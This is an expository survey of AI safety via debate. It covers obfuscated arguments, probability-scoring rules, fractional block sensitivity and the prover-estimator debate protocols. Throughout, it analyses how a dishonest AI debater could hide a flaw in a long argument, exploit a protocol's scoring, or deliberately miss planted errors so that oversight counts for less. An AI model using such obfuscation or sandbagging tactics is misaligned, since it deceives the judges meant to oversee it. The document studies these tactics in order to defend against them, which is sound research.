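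If a program is supposed to solve a whole class of problems and we know it makes mistakes, a theorem from complexity theory gives a way to find some of them. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma first published the theorem in *If NP languages are hard on the worst-case* (2005), and the 2007 version by Gutfreund and colleagues contains a full proof.

Suppose a polynomial-time program is meant to determine whether some choice of values satisfies a given logical formula. If P ≠ NP, the program must be wrong about some formula. The theorem gives a polynomial-time procedure that takes the program's code as input and produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong. The procedure works for infinitely many formula lengths.

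The procedure starts by using the program to search for solutions. If the program says "yes" to a formula, the search sets the first variable to false and then to true, and asks about each of the two shorter formulas. It continues with one that gets a "yes" and moves on to the next variable. One of three things happens:

- The program says "no" to the original formula, and the search stops.
- The program says "yes" to a formula but "no" to both of its shorter versions. These three answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.
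- Every variable gets a value. The search checks whether these values satisfy the formula, and if they don't, the program's last "yes" was wrong.

For example, a program might report that a formula containing *x* has a solution, but no solution when *x* is true and none when *x* is false. We can tell that the program has made a mistake without knowing whether the formula has a solution.

The second half of the proof asks the program about itself:

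1. Consider the statement "some formula of length *n* has a solution, but the search doesn't find it". The search never claims a solution without checking it, so if it always found one when there was one, it would be a polynomial-time method for satisfiability. If P ≠ NP, the statement is therefore true for infinitely many *n*.
2. The statement is easy to check for anyone who has the formula and its solution, because they can run the search and watch it fail. A standard translation therefore turns the statement into a formula, which has a solution exactly when the statement is true.
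3. Run the search on this new formula, with an *n* for which the statement is true. If the program contradicts itself, its contradictory answers include a mistake. If it says "no", that is a mistake, since the statement is true.
4. If the search finds a solution, the solution includes a formula of length *n* on which the search fails, along with values that satisfy it. Run the search on that formula. It must fail, and whether it ends with a "no" or a contradiction, the program has made a mistake.

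The procedure doesn't identify which of the three formulas the program gets wrong, so the method picks one at random. After adjustments for formulas of different lengths, the program gets the chosen formula wrong at least one time in six. For programs that make random choices, Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* later raised the guaranteed error rate from just under 1/6 to just under 1/3.

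#### Why this doesn't find the flaw in one argument

If a debater claimed to be able to decide satisfiability for every formula, an opponent could expose it in this way without knowing where its mistakes were. But the theorem doesn't help with a particular false argument, mainly because it finds wrong answers, and in a debate the honest side already has one. For example, if the dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime, a compositeness test shows that it isn't. The honest side still needs a step in the argument that the judge can see is false, and wrong answers to other questions don't provide one.

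The proof itself also shows that something exists without finding it. If the program answers "no" to the formula about itself, that answer is wrong because the statement is true, but the proof doesn't supply values that satisfy the formula. Without them, a judge would have to accept that P ≠ NP and that *n* is one of the lengths at which the search fails. The theorem guarantees infinitely many such lengths but doesn't identify any, so it could apply even to a program that is right about every formula anyone will ever write.

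There are also practical obstacles:

- The program has to answer yes or no to every formula. A debater can say "I don't know", or make claims about just one number.
- The procedure takes longer than the program it tests. If the program takes about *n*<sup>*a*</sup> steps, the procedure's exponent grows with *a*<sup>2</sup>, so two equally matched debaters couldn't use it on each other.
- The procedure needs the program's code, because the formula in the second half describes the program's operation step by step. For a large AI system, this formula would be enormous.

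The theorem doesn't supply trapdoors either. Gutfreund and colleagues point out that RSA encryption requires generating numbers that are hard to factor and also knowing their factors. Similarly, a challenger in a debate must know the solution to its own question to show the judge that the copy's answer is wrong, but the procedure usually produces hard formulas without their solutions.

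## Can a judge act on the claim that there is a flaw somewhere?

A judge can't safely act on the bare claim that an argument is flawed somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The claim counts as evidence only if the judge has some idea how likely the debater would be to find a flaw if there was one.

In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand, while each says the other has made a mistake. Charging the physicists points to choose the next disputed claim helps only if the honest one knows where the mistake is.

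### Why the two cases look the same

Barnes and Christiano compare two debates that they can't see how a judge would tell apart:

| | Obfuscated argument for a false answer | Long, sound argument for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The answer is false. | The answer is true. |
| Effect of errors | A few false steps make the argument invalid. | A few false steps would make the argument invalid. |
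| Size | Too large to find a flaw by random search. | Too large to find a flaw by random search. |
| What the opponent says | "Some step is wrong, but I can't say which." | "Some step is wrong, but I can't say which." |
| What happens when the judge checks a step | It almost always passes. | It always passes. |

The opponent is honest in one case and lying in the other. The conclusion that the judge can't tell which is which depends on four premises:

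1. The opponent doesn't name a false step, either because it can't find one or because there isn't one.
2. The judge can check only a small share of the steps.
3. Nothing else about the argument shows which kind it is.
4. A debater with a sound argument can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there was one.

Barnes and Christiano give three ways the last premise can hold. It may not be true that the opponent would have found a flaw. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it for a reason it can't explain to the judge, such as an intuition from having seen many examples.

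### Believing the claim or ignoring it

If the judge rejects every argument whose opponent says it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, sound argument without reading it. If the judge ignores the claim unless the opponent names the flawed step, a dishonest debater can win with any obfuscated argument. Training would make either problem worse, since AI systems would learn to object to everything or to write arguments in which nobody can find the flaw.

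Computer scientists call a debate procedure complete if an honest debater with a true answer can win, and sound if a dishonest debater with a false answer can't. If the judge believes a bare claim that there is a flaw somewhere, the procedure is no longer complete for long arguments. If the judge ignores the claim, the procedure is no longer sound.

In the factoring debate, each side makes an argument and says that the other's contains a flaw. If the judge believes both accusations, it must reject both arguments and has no answer, but if it ignores both, it has accepted two contradictory arguments. Calling a draw doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater could then force a draw whenever it was going to lose. Barnes told Filan that this worried her as much as the dishonest debater winning, since debates that always end in draws are useless.

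A judge can also decide in advance who loses when nobody can settle the matter, as criminal courts do by acquitting if the prosecution can't prove its case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the burden of proof on the debater making the argument. The opponent assigns probabilities to the steps, and the debater making the argument has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the opponent wins.

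This rule sometimes rejects a correct but fragile argument, one whose conclusion would change with small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their procedure can't distinguish correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones, and they would rather reject a correct argument than accept an incorrect one. An honest debater can still win if it can find an argument for its answer that isn't so fragile. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues also make fragile arguments lose.

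How much a judge loses by rejecting a fragile argument depends on what the judge needs the answer for. If an AI system proposes a risky plan, the judge can turn it down and lose only the plan's benefits. But a doctor deciding whether a patient needs surgery has to either operate or not, and rejecting a fragile argument for operating gives no reason to think the patient is better off without surgery.

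### Saying "A or B is wrong" with probabilities

The honest debater at least needs a consistent way to state what it knows. Barnes and Christiano let debaters answer with probabilities, which causes a problem when claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater supports its answer with two claims, *A* and *B*. The honest debater knows that exactly one is false but doesn't know which, so it says each is 50% likely to be true. A judge who multiplies these numbers gets a 25% chance that both are true, although the honest debater is certain that they aren't both true.

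Barnes and Christiano's solution is conditioning. When a debater supports its case with several questions and answers, both debaters answer each question assuming that this debater's earlier answers are true. The honest debater now says that *A* is 50% likely and that *B* is 0% likely if *A* is true, which gives the correct product of zero.

The same method works for longer lists. In the argument that 8,051 is prime, the dishonest debater made eight claims, each saying that a certain interval contains no factor. Suppose the honest debater knows from a compositeness test that one claim is false, and considers each equally likely to be the false one:

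| Interval | Chance that it has no factor | Chance if no earlier interval has a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| 13–23 | 7/8 | 6/7 |
| 24–34 | 7/8 | 5/6 |
| 35–45 | 7/8 | 4/5 |
| 46–56 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 57–67 | 7/8 | 2/3 |
| 68–78 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| 79–89 | 7/8 | 0 |
| **Product** | **about 34%** | **0** |

Without conditioning, the honest debater seems to admit a 34% chance that 8,051 is prime, but with conditioning, its answers correctly imply that the chance is zero.

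The 0 in the last row doesn't locate the flaw, even though 83 is in that interval, because the 0 would appear in the last row whatever the order of the intervals. If the dishonest debater had listed them in reverse, the honest debater would have given a probability of 0 to the true claim about 2–12. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed something similar in one of their physics examples, where the honest debater's probabilities were the same as those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

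The honest debater can defend the 0 only by going back to its original evidence, because showing that 8,051 must have a factor from 79 to 89 if it has none from 2 to 78 requires showing that 8,051 is composite. So the debate again depends on whether the judge trusts the compositeness test. If the judge looks at one of the other intervals instead, the honest debater has said only that the claim is probably true, and it usually is.

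### Checking steps at random

The judge could ignore what the debaters say and check some steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, at most one of which is false, and the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have a false leaf. The judge checks twenty different leaves and all of them pass.

If the argument is sound, this was certain to happen. If it has a false leaf, the chance that twenty random checks miss it is 980 in 1,000, or 98%. The result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it tells the judge very little. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is sound is now

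1 / (1 + 0.98) ≈ 50.5%.

After *k* clean checks, the probability is 1 / (2 − *k*/1,000):

| Clean checks | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9% |
| 948 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The judge needs 948 clean checks to reach 95%, which means reading nearly the whole argument. With a million leaves, twenty clean checks would raise the probability from 50% to 50.0005%. Random checks work much better if a false conclusion needs many false leaves. If it needed at least 100 false leaves out of 1,000, twenty clean checks would raise the probability to about 89%.

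These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge gets one check in a hundred wrong, a sound argument with 1,000 leaves would fail about ten checks, and an argument with one false leaf would fail about eleven. That difference is too small to notice, so the judge's error rate has to be well below one in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano thought even 99% confidence about a single leaf was probably too much to expect from a judge, though some of their honest physics arguments needed it.

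#### Many debates instead of one

Random checks are more useful in training, where the system takes part in many debates and only its average score matters. Their usefulness depends on how the judge scores probabilities. If the win went to whichever debater was more confident in the right outcome, debaters would gain by exaggerating. For example, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater who says 98% would lose 98% of the time to a dishonest one who says 99.99%.

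Barnes and Christiano instead award points according to how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's, and train the debaters to maximize their expected score. One such rule uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example, the honest debater would lose 0.02 points when the claim is true, but gain 5.3 points when it is false. On average, it would gain points.

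This also works for an argument with 1,000 leaves. Suppose the opponent says each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, while the debater making the argument says 99.9999%. The judge checks one random leaf in each debate. Over a thousand debates, the opponent loses about one point on the true leaves. If the argument contains one false leaf, the opponent also gains 6.9 points each time the judge checks that leaf, which happens once on average. If the argument is sound, the opponent gains nothing. So on average, the opponent scores better by saying there is a flaw only when there is one.

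However, the reward is rare, and the judge learns almost nothing from any one debate. Even when there is a false leaf, a run of a thousand debates would miss it about 37% of the time. A tree with a million leaves would need something like a million debates. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify arguments too large for people to understand, but that these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

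### When failing to find a flaw is evidence

A debater may be much better at finding flaws than someone who checks steps at random. Let *f* be the chance that the debater would find a flaw and show it to the judge if there was one. If the debater finds nothing and the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the argument is sound becomes 1 / (2 − *f*). The same formula applies to random checks, where *f* is the share of the leaves that the judge checked. The probability rises only to about 50.5% if *f* is 2%, but to about 99% if *f* is 99%.

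The value of a debate to its judge therefore depends on *f*. The transcript alone doesn't show *f*, and Barnes told Filan that the transcript shouldn't necessarily convince the judge.

In the factoring example, *f* is very different for the two arguments. Suppose the chance of finding a mistake in the short proof behind the compositeness test is 99%, and the chance of finding a factor is practically zero. Each debater claims that the other's argument has a flaw, but neither can locate one. If RSA-2048 is composite, this is what the judge should expect. If it is prime, the proof is flawed, and there was only a 1% chance that nobody would find the flaw. Starting from even odds, the judge should now be about 99% sure that the number is composite, and should find the dishonest debater's claim much less credible than the honest debater's.

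The judge doesn't have to understand number theory for this, but needs a reliable estimate of *f*. For factoring, the estimate comes from decades of public attempts. Few other questions have such a record, and even experts can overestimate their ability to find mistakes. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

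One could try to measure *f* by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many the opponent finds. But the result would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were equally hard to find. The proposal in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* to test a debater on numbers with known factors had the same problem. A dishonest opponent would also have a reason to miss planted errors on purpose, because if it seems bad at finding flaws, its failure to find one in a sound argument counts for less. The opponent should therefore be unable to recognize planted errors, and it should lose points for missing them.

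### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. The judge would then decide a question about the whole argument, such as whether a capable person could find a flaw in it, without having to find one.

Barnes agreed in the comments that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify to the judge. Someone who has solved many physics problems might feel that one approach will be messier than another. This feeling can be reliable, but the evidence for it is all the problems the person has solved. The judge can't go through them all, and a dishonest debater can claim to have the opposite feeling.

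Even experts can recognize suspicious arguments only in fields they know. Barnes told Filan that if an opponent made a strange argument about mechanics, she might notice that an argument from energy would usually be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges are in this position for most questions. A dishonest debater only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge, not to the other debater.

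The judge could also ban certain types of argument, such as lists of unsearched intervals. But a general ban on long arguments in which every step has to be true would also rule out many honest ones. Two honest arguments about physics problems were partly written out, and one had around thirty steps with less than half of it expanded.

Barnes also suggested, in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances that a judge could learn to recognize. A dishonest debater has to avoid contradicting itself, which she thought might be difficult even for claims that rest on patterns in a huge amount of data. For example, a system might have learned to translate a language from texts in that language alone, so the judge has no translations to compare with. A debater that lied about what a sentence means would have to stay consistent with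 how the same words are used everywhere else.

The reply to her comment suggested a test for tasks in which more work keeps producing better answers. The judge could give one debater more computing time, then give the other more, and see whether the winner changes. If the debater with more time always wins, the judge knows that the result reflects effort, not truth. The test doesn't help with factoring, which gives no partial progress. To rule out such cases in general, someone would have to show that they always have extra structure the honest debater can use, such as a way to plant test questions. Nobody has shown this, and the hash problem with a fixed output suggests that it may not always be true.

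## When can a debater expose a flaw without knowing where it is?

A debater can expose a flaw without knowing where it is if the false conclusion needs many false subclaims. The debater can then pick subclaims at random and will soon find a false one. If one false subclaim is enough to support the conclusion, a random search will usually miss it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., October 2026) turns this idea into a debate protocol. In its example, an AI system defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the system says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the system's 66 claims are false. Someone who checks ten of the 66 at random will find a false one at least 96% of the time.

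If the system lists 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, a single false claim among those 50 is enough to overturn the majority, and an opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

The opponent who checks ten papers doesn't know which claims are false. They don't need to know that the conclusion is false either, because they would check the same way if it were true.

### Measuring how well an argument can hide an error

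Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a number from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of the input a procedure has to look at. The definition starts with a claim, *q* subclaims that each have a yes-or-no answer, and a rule that combines those answers into an answer for the claim. The rule could be a majority vote, for example, or a conjunction, which gives "yes" only if every answer is "yes".

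A set of answers is a sensitive block if changing all of them at once reverses the result. For example, a debater might claim that a drug works because the trial was properly randomized (*R*) and at least two of three analyses (*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> and *A*<sub>3</sub>) found an effect. The debater answers "yes" to all four subclaims. Changing the answer to *R* alone reverses the result, and so does changing the answers to any two of the analysis subclaims, but changing only one of those doesn't.

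A liar needs the false answers to form a sensitive block, since otherwise the conclusion would still be true. To hide them, the liar can vary which block is false, so that no single answer is false very often. Fractional block sensitivity gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> and makes the total as large as possible:

maximize Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where each *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for every answer *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* add up to at most 1.

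In the drug example, the best choice is a weight of 1 for the block {*R*} and 1/2 for each of the three pairs of analyses. Each analysis is in two pairs, so the weights of those pairs add up to 1, as required. The weights total 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 turns them into probabilities. A liar who makes *R* false 40% of the time and each pair of analyses false 20% of the time always has a false conclusion, but no answer is false more than 40% of the time.

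An older measure, block sensitivity, is the largest number of sensitive blocks one can choose without any overlap. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) describes the fractional version as allowing overlaps but limiting the total weight of the blocks that contain each answer. In the drug example, one can choose at most two blocks that don't overlap, such as {*R*} and {*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>}, so block sensitivity would understate how well the liar can hide.

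### The checker's side

This kind of problem, in which one maximizes a sum under limits on other sums, is called a linear program. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the dual describes the best way to look for the error. Each answer *i* gets a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub>:

minimize Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where each *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block *B*, the weights of the answers in *B* add up to at least 1.

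For the drug, the best weights are 1 for *R* and 1/2 for each analysis, which again add up to 2.5. A checker who chooses in proportion to these weights picks *R* 40% of the time and each analysis 20%. The checker then has a 40% chance of finding a flaw, whether *R* is false or two analyses are. A checker who chose evenly among the four subclaims would find a false *R* only 25% of the time.

The liar's total can never be larger than the checker's:

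Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> (Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> (Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>) ≤ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first step uses the fact that the checker's weights add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block, and the last uses the liar's limit of 1 on every answer. By a standard theorem about linear programs, the best totals are equal, and their common value is the sensitivity ρ. With one look, the checker can always find a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and no checker can do better against a liar who hides as well as possible.

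### Votes and conjunctions

For a majority vote among 99 answers, if a debater claims *k* "yes" answers, at least *k* − 49 of them must be false for the result to be wrong. The checker can give each "yes" a weight of 1/(*k* − 49) and ignore the "no" answers, so ρ = *k*/(*k* − 49):

| Claimed "yes" answers out of 99 | False answers needed | ρ | Chance that one look finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
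| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

Li and colleagues round the third case to ρ = 4. With two thirds of the answers claimed to be "yes" and a threshold of one half, at least one sixth of all the answers must be false, which is a quarter of the "yes" answers. The number of papers barely affects ρ, which would still be about 4 with 9,999 papers instead of 99.

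A conjunction of *q* "yes" answers has ρ = *q*. Each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so both the liar and the checker can give every answer a weight of 1. This is the largest value possible for *q* answers, because a weight of 1 on every answer always satisfies the checker's conditions. The list of eight intervals in the argument that 8,051 is prime has ρ = 8.

The sensitivity depends on the answers as well as the rule. Suppose the claim is that at least one of the eight intervals *does* contain a factor, and the debater answers "yes" for 79–89 and "no" for the rest. The claim can be false only if that "yes" is false, so ρ = 1 and the checker knows which answer to check. The same is true whenever a debater claims that something exists and says where it is.

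Results that tolerate some wrong answers also have low sensitivity. If the result stays the same whenever fewer than a tenth of the answers are wrong, every sensitive block contains at least a tenth of the answers. A weight of 10/*q* on each answer is then enough, so ρ is at most 10 even if *q* is a million. Chen and colleagues use a condition of this kind in *How to Avoid Debate* to check long computations without a second debater.

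### A debate that limits sensitivity

In the protocol, a debater called Alice defends an answer and a debater called Bob looks for errors. Everyone agrees beforehand on the combining rule, the number of levels *d* and a limit on ρ. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one. If the rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave for the claim, she loses.
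2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it's above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the dual weights as odds, and it becomes the current claim.

After *d* levels, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

If ρ is limited to 4, a dishonest Alice who lists eight intervals loses at step 2, even though nobody has located the false one. She could stay within the limit by halving the range at each level, since a conjunction of two claims has ρ = 2. But she would then need 1,024 levels to get from the full range for RSA-2048 to single numbers that the judge can check, and a debate with twenty levels would end long before that.

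Bob needs only the rule and Alice's answers, not an opinion about the question, so a computer program could do his job. For a majority vote, the calculation is a single division. For an irregular rule with many subclaims, the linear program can have exponentially many conditions, so in practice the rule has to be simple or *q* has to be small.

#### Why Bob keeps hold of a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and she has passed both checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

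1. If we corrected every answer in *B*, all the answers would be right, and the rule would give the right answer to the claim.
2. Alice's own answers make the rule give the wrong one. So *B* isn't empty, and changing all the answers in it reverses the result, which makes it a sensitive block.
3. The dual weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ.
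4. So Bob picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ, and the next claim is also one that Alice answered falsely.

Bob never learns what *B* is. His odds work for every sensitive block, so they work for whichever one Alice has used.

The same bound holds at each level, whatever happened before. If Alice's first answer is false, the chance that she loses is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × ... × (1/ρ) = ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

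This has the same form as the *q*<sup>−*d*</sup> chance of guessing a single hidden path, with ρ in place of *q*. For five levels of votes among 99 papers, with a limit of 4, the chance is at least 1 in 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. The tree has 99<sup>5</sup> leaves, or about 9.5 billion. A conjunction of the same size would have ρ = 99, and Bob would find its only false leaf about once in 9.5 billion debates.

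A 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie is still small, so the judge has to repeat the debate. If Alice is lying, the chance that she wins *m* debates in a row is at most (1 − ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>, which falls below 1% after 4,714 debates. In general, about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> × ln *n* repetitions reduce the chance of missing a lie to 1 in *n*. The judge answers one question per debate, or 4,714 in total, for a tree with 9.5 billion leaves. As with spot checks on a long argument, the judge has to make errors much less often than debates expose flaws.

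An honest Alice always wins if she knows the right answer to every subclaim she uses and has a tree in which every split stays within the limit when the answers are right. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each individual question.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. It holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and the two can see the whole tree and ask Alice anything. But they can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking for a human judgment, at most *m* times in total.

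Suppose a tree's conclusion is true and every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then, for any checker, some other set of human judgments makes the conclusion false but changes the chance that the checker accepts it by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

The proof finds a place where the checker rarely looks. A checker who queries twenty leaves in a conjunction of 1,000 must query some leaf at most 2% of the time, so if we make that leaf false, the checker notices at most 2% of the time. For other rules, we can use the liar's weights to show that the checker queries some sensitive block similarly rarely, and the sensitivities of the levels multiply to at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

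A checker who is right 99% of the time in both situations therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgments. With five levels, that is about a thousand for ρ = 4 and about 9.3 billion for conjunctions of 99. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict this, because the lower bound includes the debater's questions as well as the judge's. The judge asks one question, but the honest debater has to work out the whole record first.

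The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask, and one judgment gives no information about another. The bound doesn't apply to factoring because arithmetic facts depend on each other. Whether 83 divides 8,051 can't be changed while everything else stays the same, and a compositeness test shows that some leaf is false without examining any of them.

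There are much stronger ways to check a claim about ordinary computations, which aren't black boxes. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would work for human judgment, because they would require something like the code that produces that judgment. But they suggest that a weaker assumption than treating human judgment as a complete black box might allow better protocols, and that any progress within this framework has to come from weakening that assumption.

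### Making the other side point

A different protocol moves the job of locating anything from Bob to Alice. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarize it. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely he thinks each subclaim is:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each one is true.
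3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, the judge decides whether it is true.

At the end, Alice gains the difference between Bob's probability and the truth (1 or 0) if she was right about the direction of his error, and loses it if she was wrong. In every round, she also gains points if she correctly predicted that Bob's probabilities for the subclaims would not fit the one he gave earlier for the claim. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in a lie wins back anything she lost before.

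Suppose a dishonest Alice makes *q* subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each has a 1/*q* chance of being false. With *q* = 8, he gives every subclaim a probability of 7/8. Alice now has to pick one and say which way he's wrong:

| Alice's choice says that 7/8 is | If the subclaim is true (7 times in 8) | If it is false (1 time in 8) | Average |
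|---|---|---|---|
| too low | gains 1/8 | loses 7/8 | 0 |
| too high | loses 1/8 | gains 7/8 | 0 |

Alice can't gain from this, because she knows nothing that would make her estimates more accurate than Bob's. If she does it again with eight new subclaims, he gives each a 1/64 chance of being false, and he's usually off by only 1/64. She would win an ordinary debate because Bob can't point to the false subclaim, but she can't win here without showing that one of his probabilities is wrong.

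The result changes if Alice secretly knows where the flaw is. She can then pick the false subclaim, say that 7/8 is too high, and gain 7/8. When a reader asked about this case, Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar model that can see her thoughts or context, but that the guarantee wouldn't hold if she were a stronger or very different model.

#### The error in the first version

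The protocol as first published in June 2025 let Alice exploit correct probabilities. Bob's estimates for the subclaims could depend on one another, as in the earlier table for 8,051, where the last interval was certain to contain a factor if all the others were factor-free. For the consistency check, answers were drawn at random, one by one, according to Bob's estimates. When Alice picked a subclaim, the next round started from Bob's estimate for it *given the answers drawn so far*.

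In the example with eight subclaims, the first seven come out true in one draw out of eight. One of the eight must be false, so Bob's estimate for the last is 0. Alice picks that subclaim and says 0 is too low. Because the draw is random and independent of where the flaw is, the last subclaim is in fact true seven times out of eight. If the judge settled it next, she would gain 7/8 on average. In the other draws, the false answer comes up earlier, and Bob's estimate for every later subclaim is 1. Alice picks one of those, says 1 is too high, and gains 1/8 on average. She therefore gains on average whichever draw comes up, without knowing anything about the flaw.

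The proofs in the version corrected in July 2026 use Bob's overall probability for each subclaim, which is 7/8 whatever the draw. But this makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob's errors can now combine. If three subclaims are true and any two of them are enough for the claim to be true, Bob can say that, for each pair, there's a 5% chance that exactly those two are false. He is then off by 10 percentage points on each subclaim and by 15 on the claim.

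Fractional block sensitivity is the largest factor by which such errors can grow from the subclaims to the claim above them. Here it's 1.5. For a conjunction of 1,000 true subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He is then off by 0.1 percentage points on every subclaim and completely wrong about the conclusion. An honest Alice can point only to a tiny error, so her reward is tiny.

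An argument is stable if this growth is limited at every level. Li and colleagues use the same condition, and it has the same drawback here, which is that the reward an honest Alice can count on falls by a factor of ρ with every level.

#### Cost and average-case guarantee

Bob's best estimates are obvious in the worked example, but in general he may face subclaims that he doesn't know how to estimate. The proof shows that there is always a set of probabilities for him that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and that a procedure of limited size can produce them. The proof builds this procedure in steps, each correcting a difference that Alice could still detect. But every correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so we can't run the construction. Training would have to find Bob's strategy some other way.

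The procedure also takes a lot of computation. It assigns a probability to each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> possible combinations of answers, and the bound on its size contains a factor of at least 4<sup>*q*</sup>. That factor is about 65,000 for eight subclaims and over a trillion for twenty, so the protocol is practical only if it splits each claim into only a few subclaims. A vote among 99 papers would be far too large, though it would hardly make Bob's job harder in the protocol of Li and colleagues.

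The guarantee also covers less, because Bob's probabilities have to be right only on average across the questions that come up, and only as far as Alice can tell. Training for the highest average score should produce a system that answers most questions truthfully, but the judge in any single debate can't conclude from the score that the answer is right.

Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's. Training would need to update him several times for every update to her, to keep him close to his best reply. In the newer protocol, his odds come from the linear program and don't depend on her strategy.

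### Sound arguments that lose

In both protocols, a sound argument can lose because it is fragile. An honest proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000. If the limit is 4, Alice loses in the first round even though every step is correct. The judge could raise the limit to 1,000, but Bob would then need thousands of debates to find a flaw in a proof with only 1,000 steps.

Even the honest side of the factoring debate has this problem. The calculation showing that RSA-2048 is composite takes about two thousand squarings, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the result. The calculation would meet a limit of 4 only if the judge accepted everything the computer did as one step.

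Splitting such an argument into smaller pieces doesn't help. If the tree repeatedly cuts a computation in half, every split is a conjunction of two claims with ρ = 2, which is within the limit. But with a million steps and twenty levels, Bob finds a single wrong step only about once in 2<sup>20</sup> debates, no more often than by choosing a step at random. He does better than random choice only when ρ is smaller than *q*, and here they are equal.

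Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim the judge checks and taking a majority vote. The idea comes from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In the first version of the protocol, this was enough to make an argument stable. But it doesn't reduce the sensitivity of a conjunction once errors can combine. With 1,000 steps and 99 pieces of evidence for each, a liar can still choose one step and make all the evidence for it false. There are 1,000 ways to do this, so ρ is at least 1,000.

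If the 99 pieces of evidence are independent, they are very unlikely to all be wrong, and a judge who knew they were independent could dismiss that possibility. But the judge might not know, since 99 papers may all rely on the same dataset. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can reliably tell whether they're independent, and leave the question open.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural for questions that depend on human judgment. They say we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments at every step and would fail if any one of them changed. This is persuasive for a literature review, where a careful analyst would already check whether the conclusion survives dropping any single study. It's less persuasive for proofs and computer programs, where each step can be certain and the result normally depends on a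 long series of steps all being correct. Doubly-efficient debate handles these, but only when the debaters can write out or redo the whole proof or computation.

### What Barnes made of the result

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She added that the authors say something similar and called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Irving agreed.

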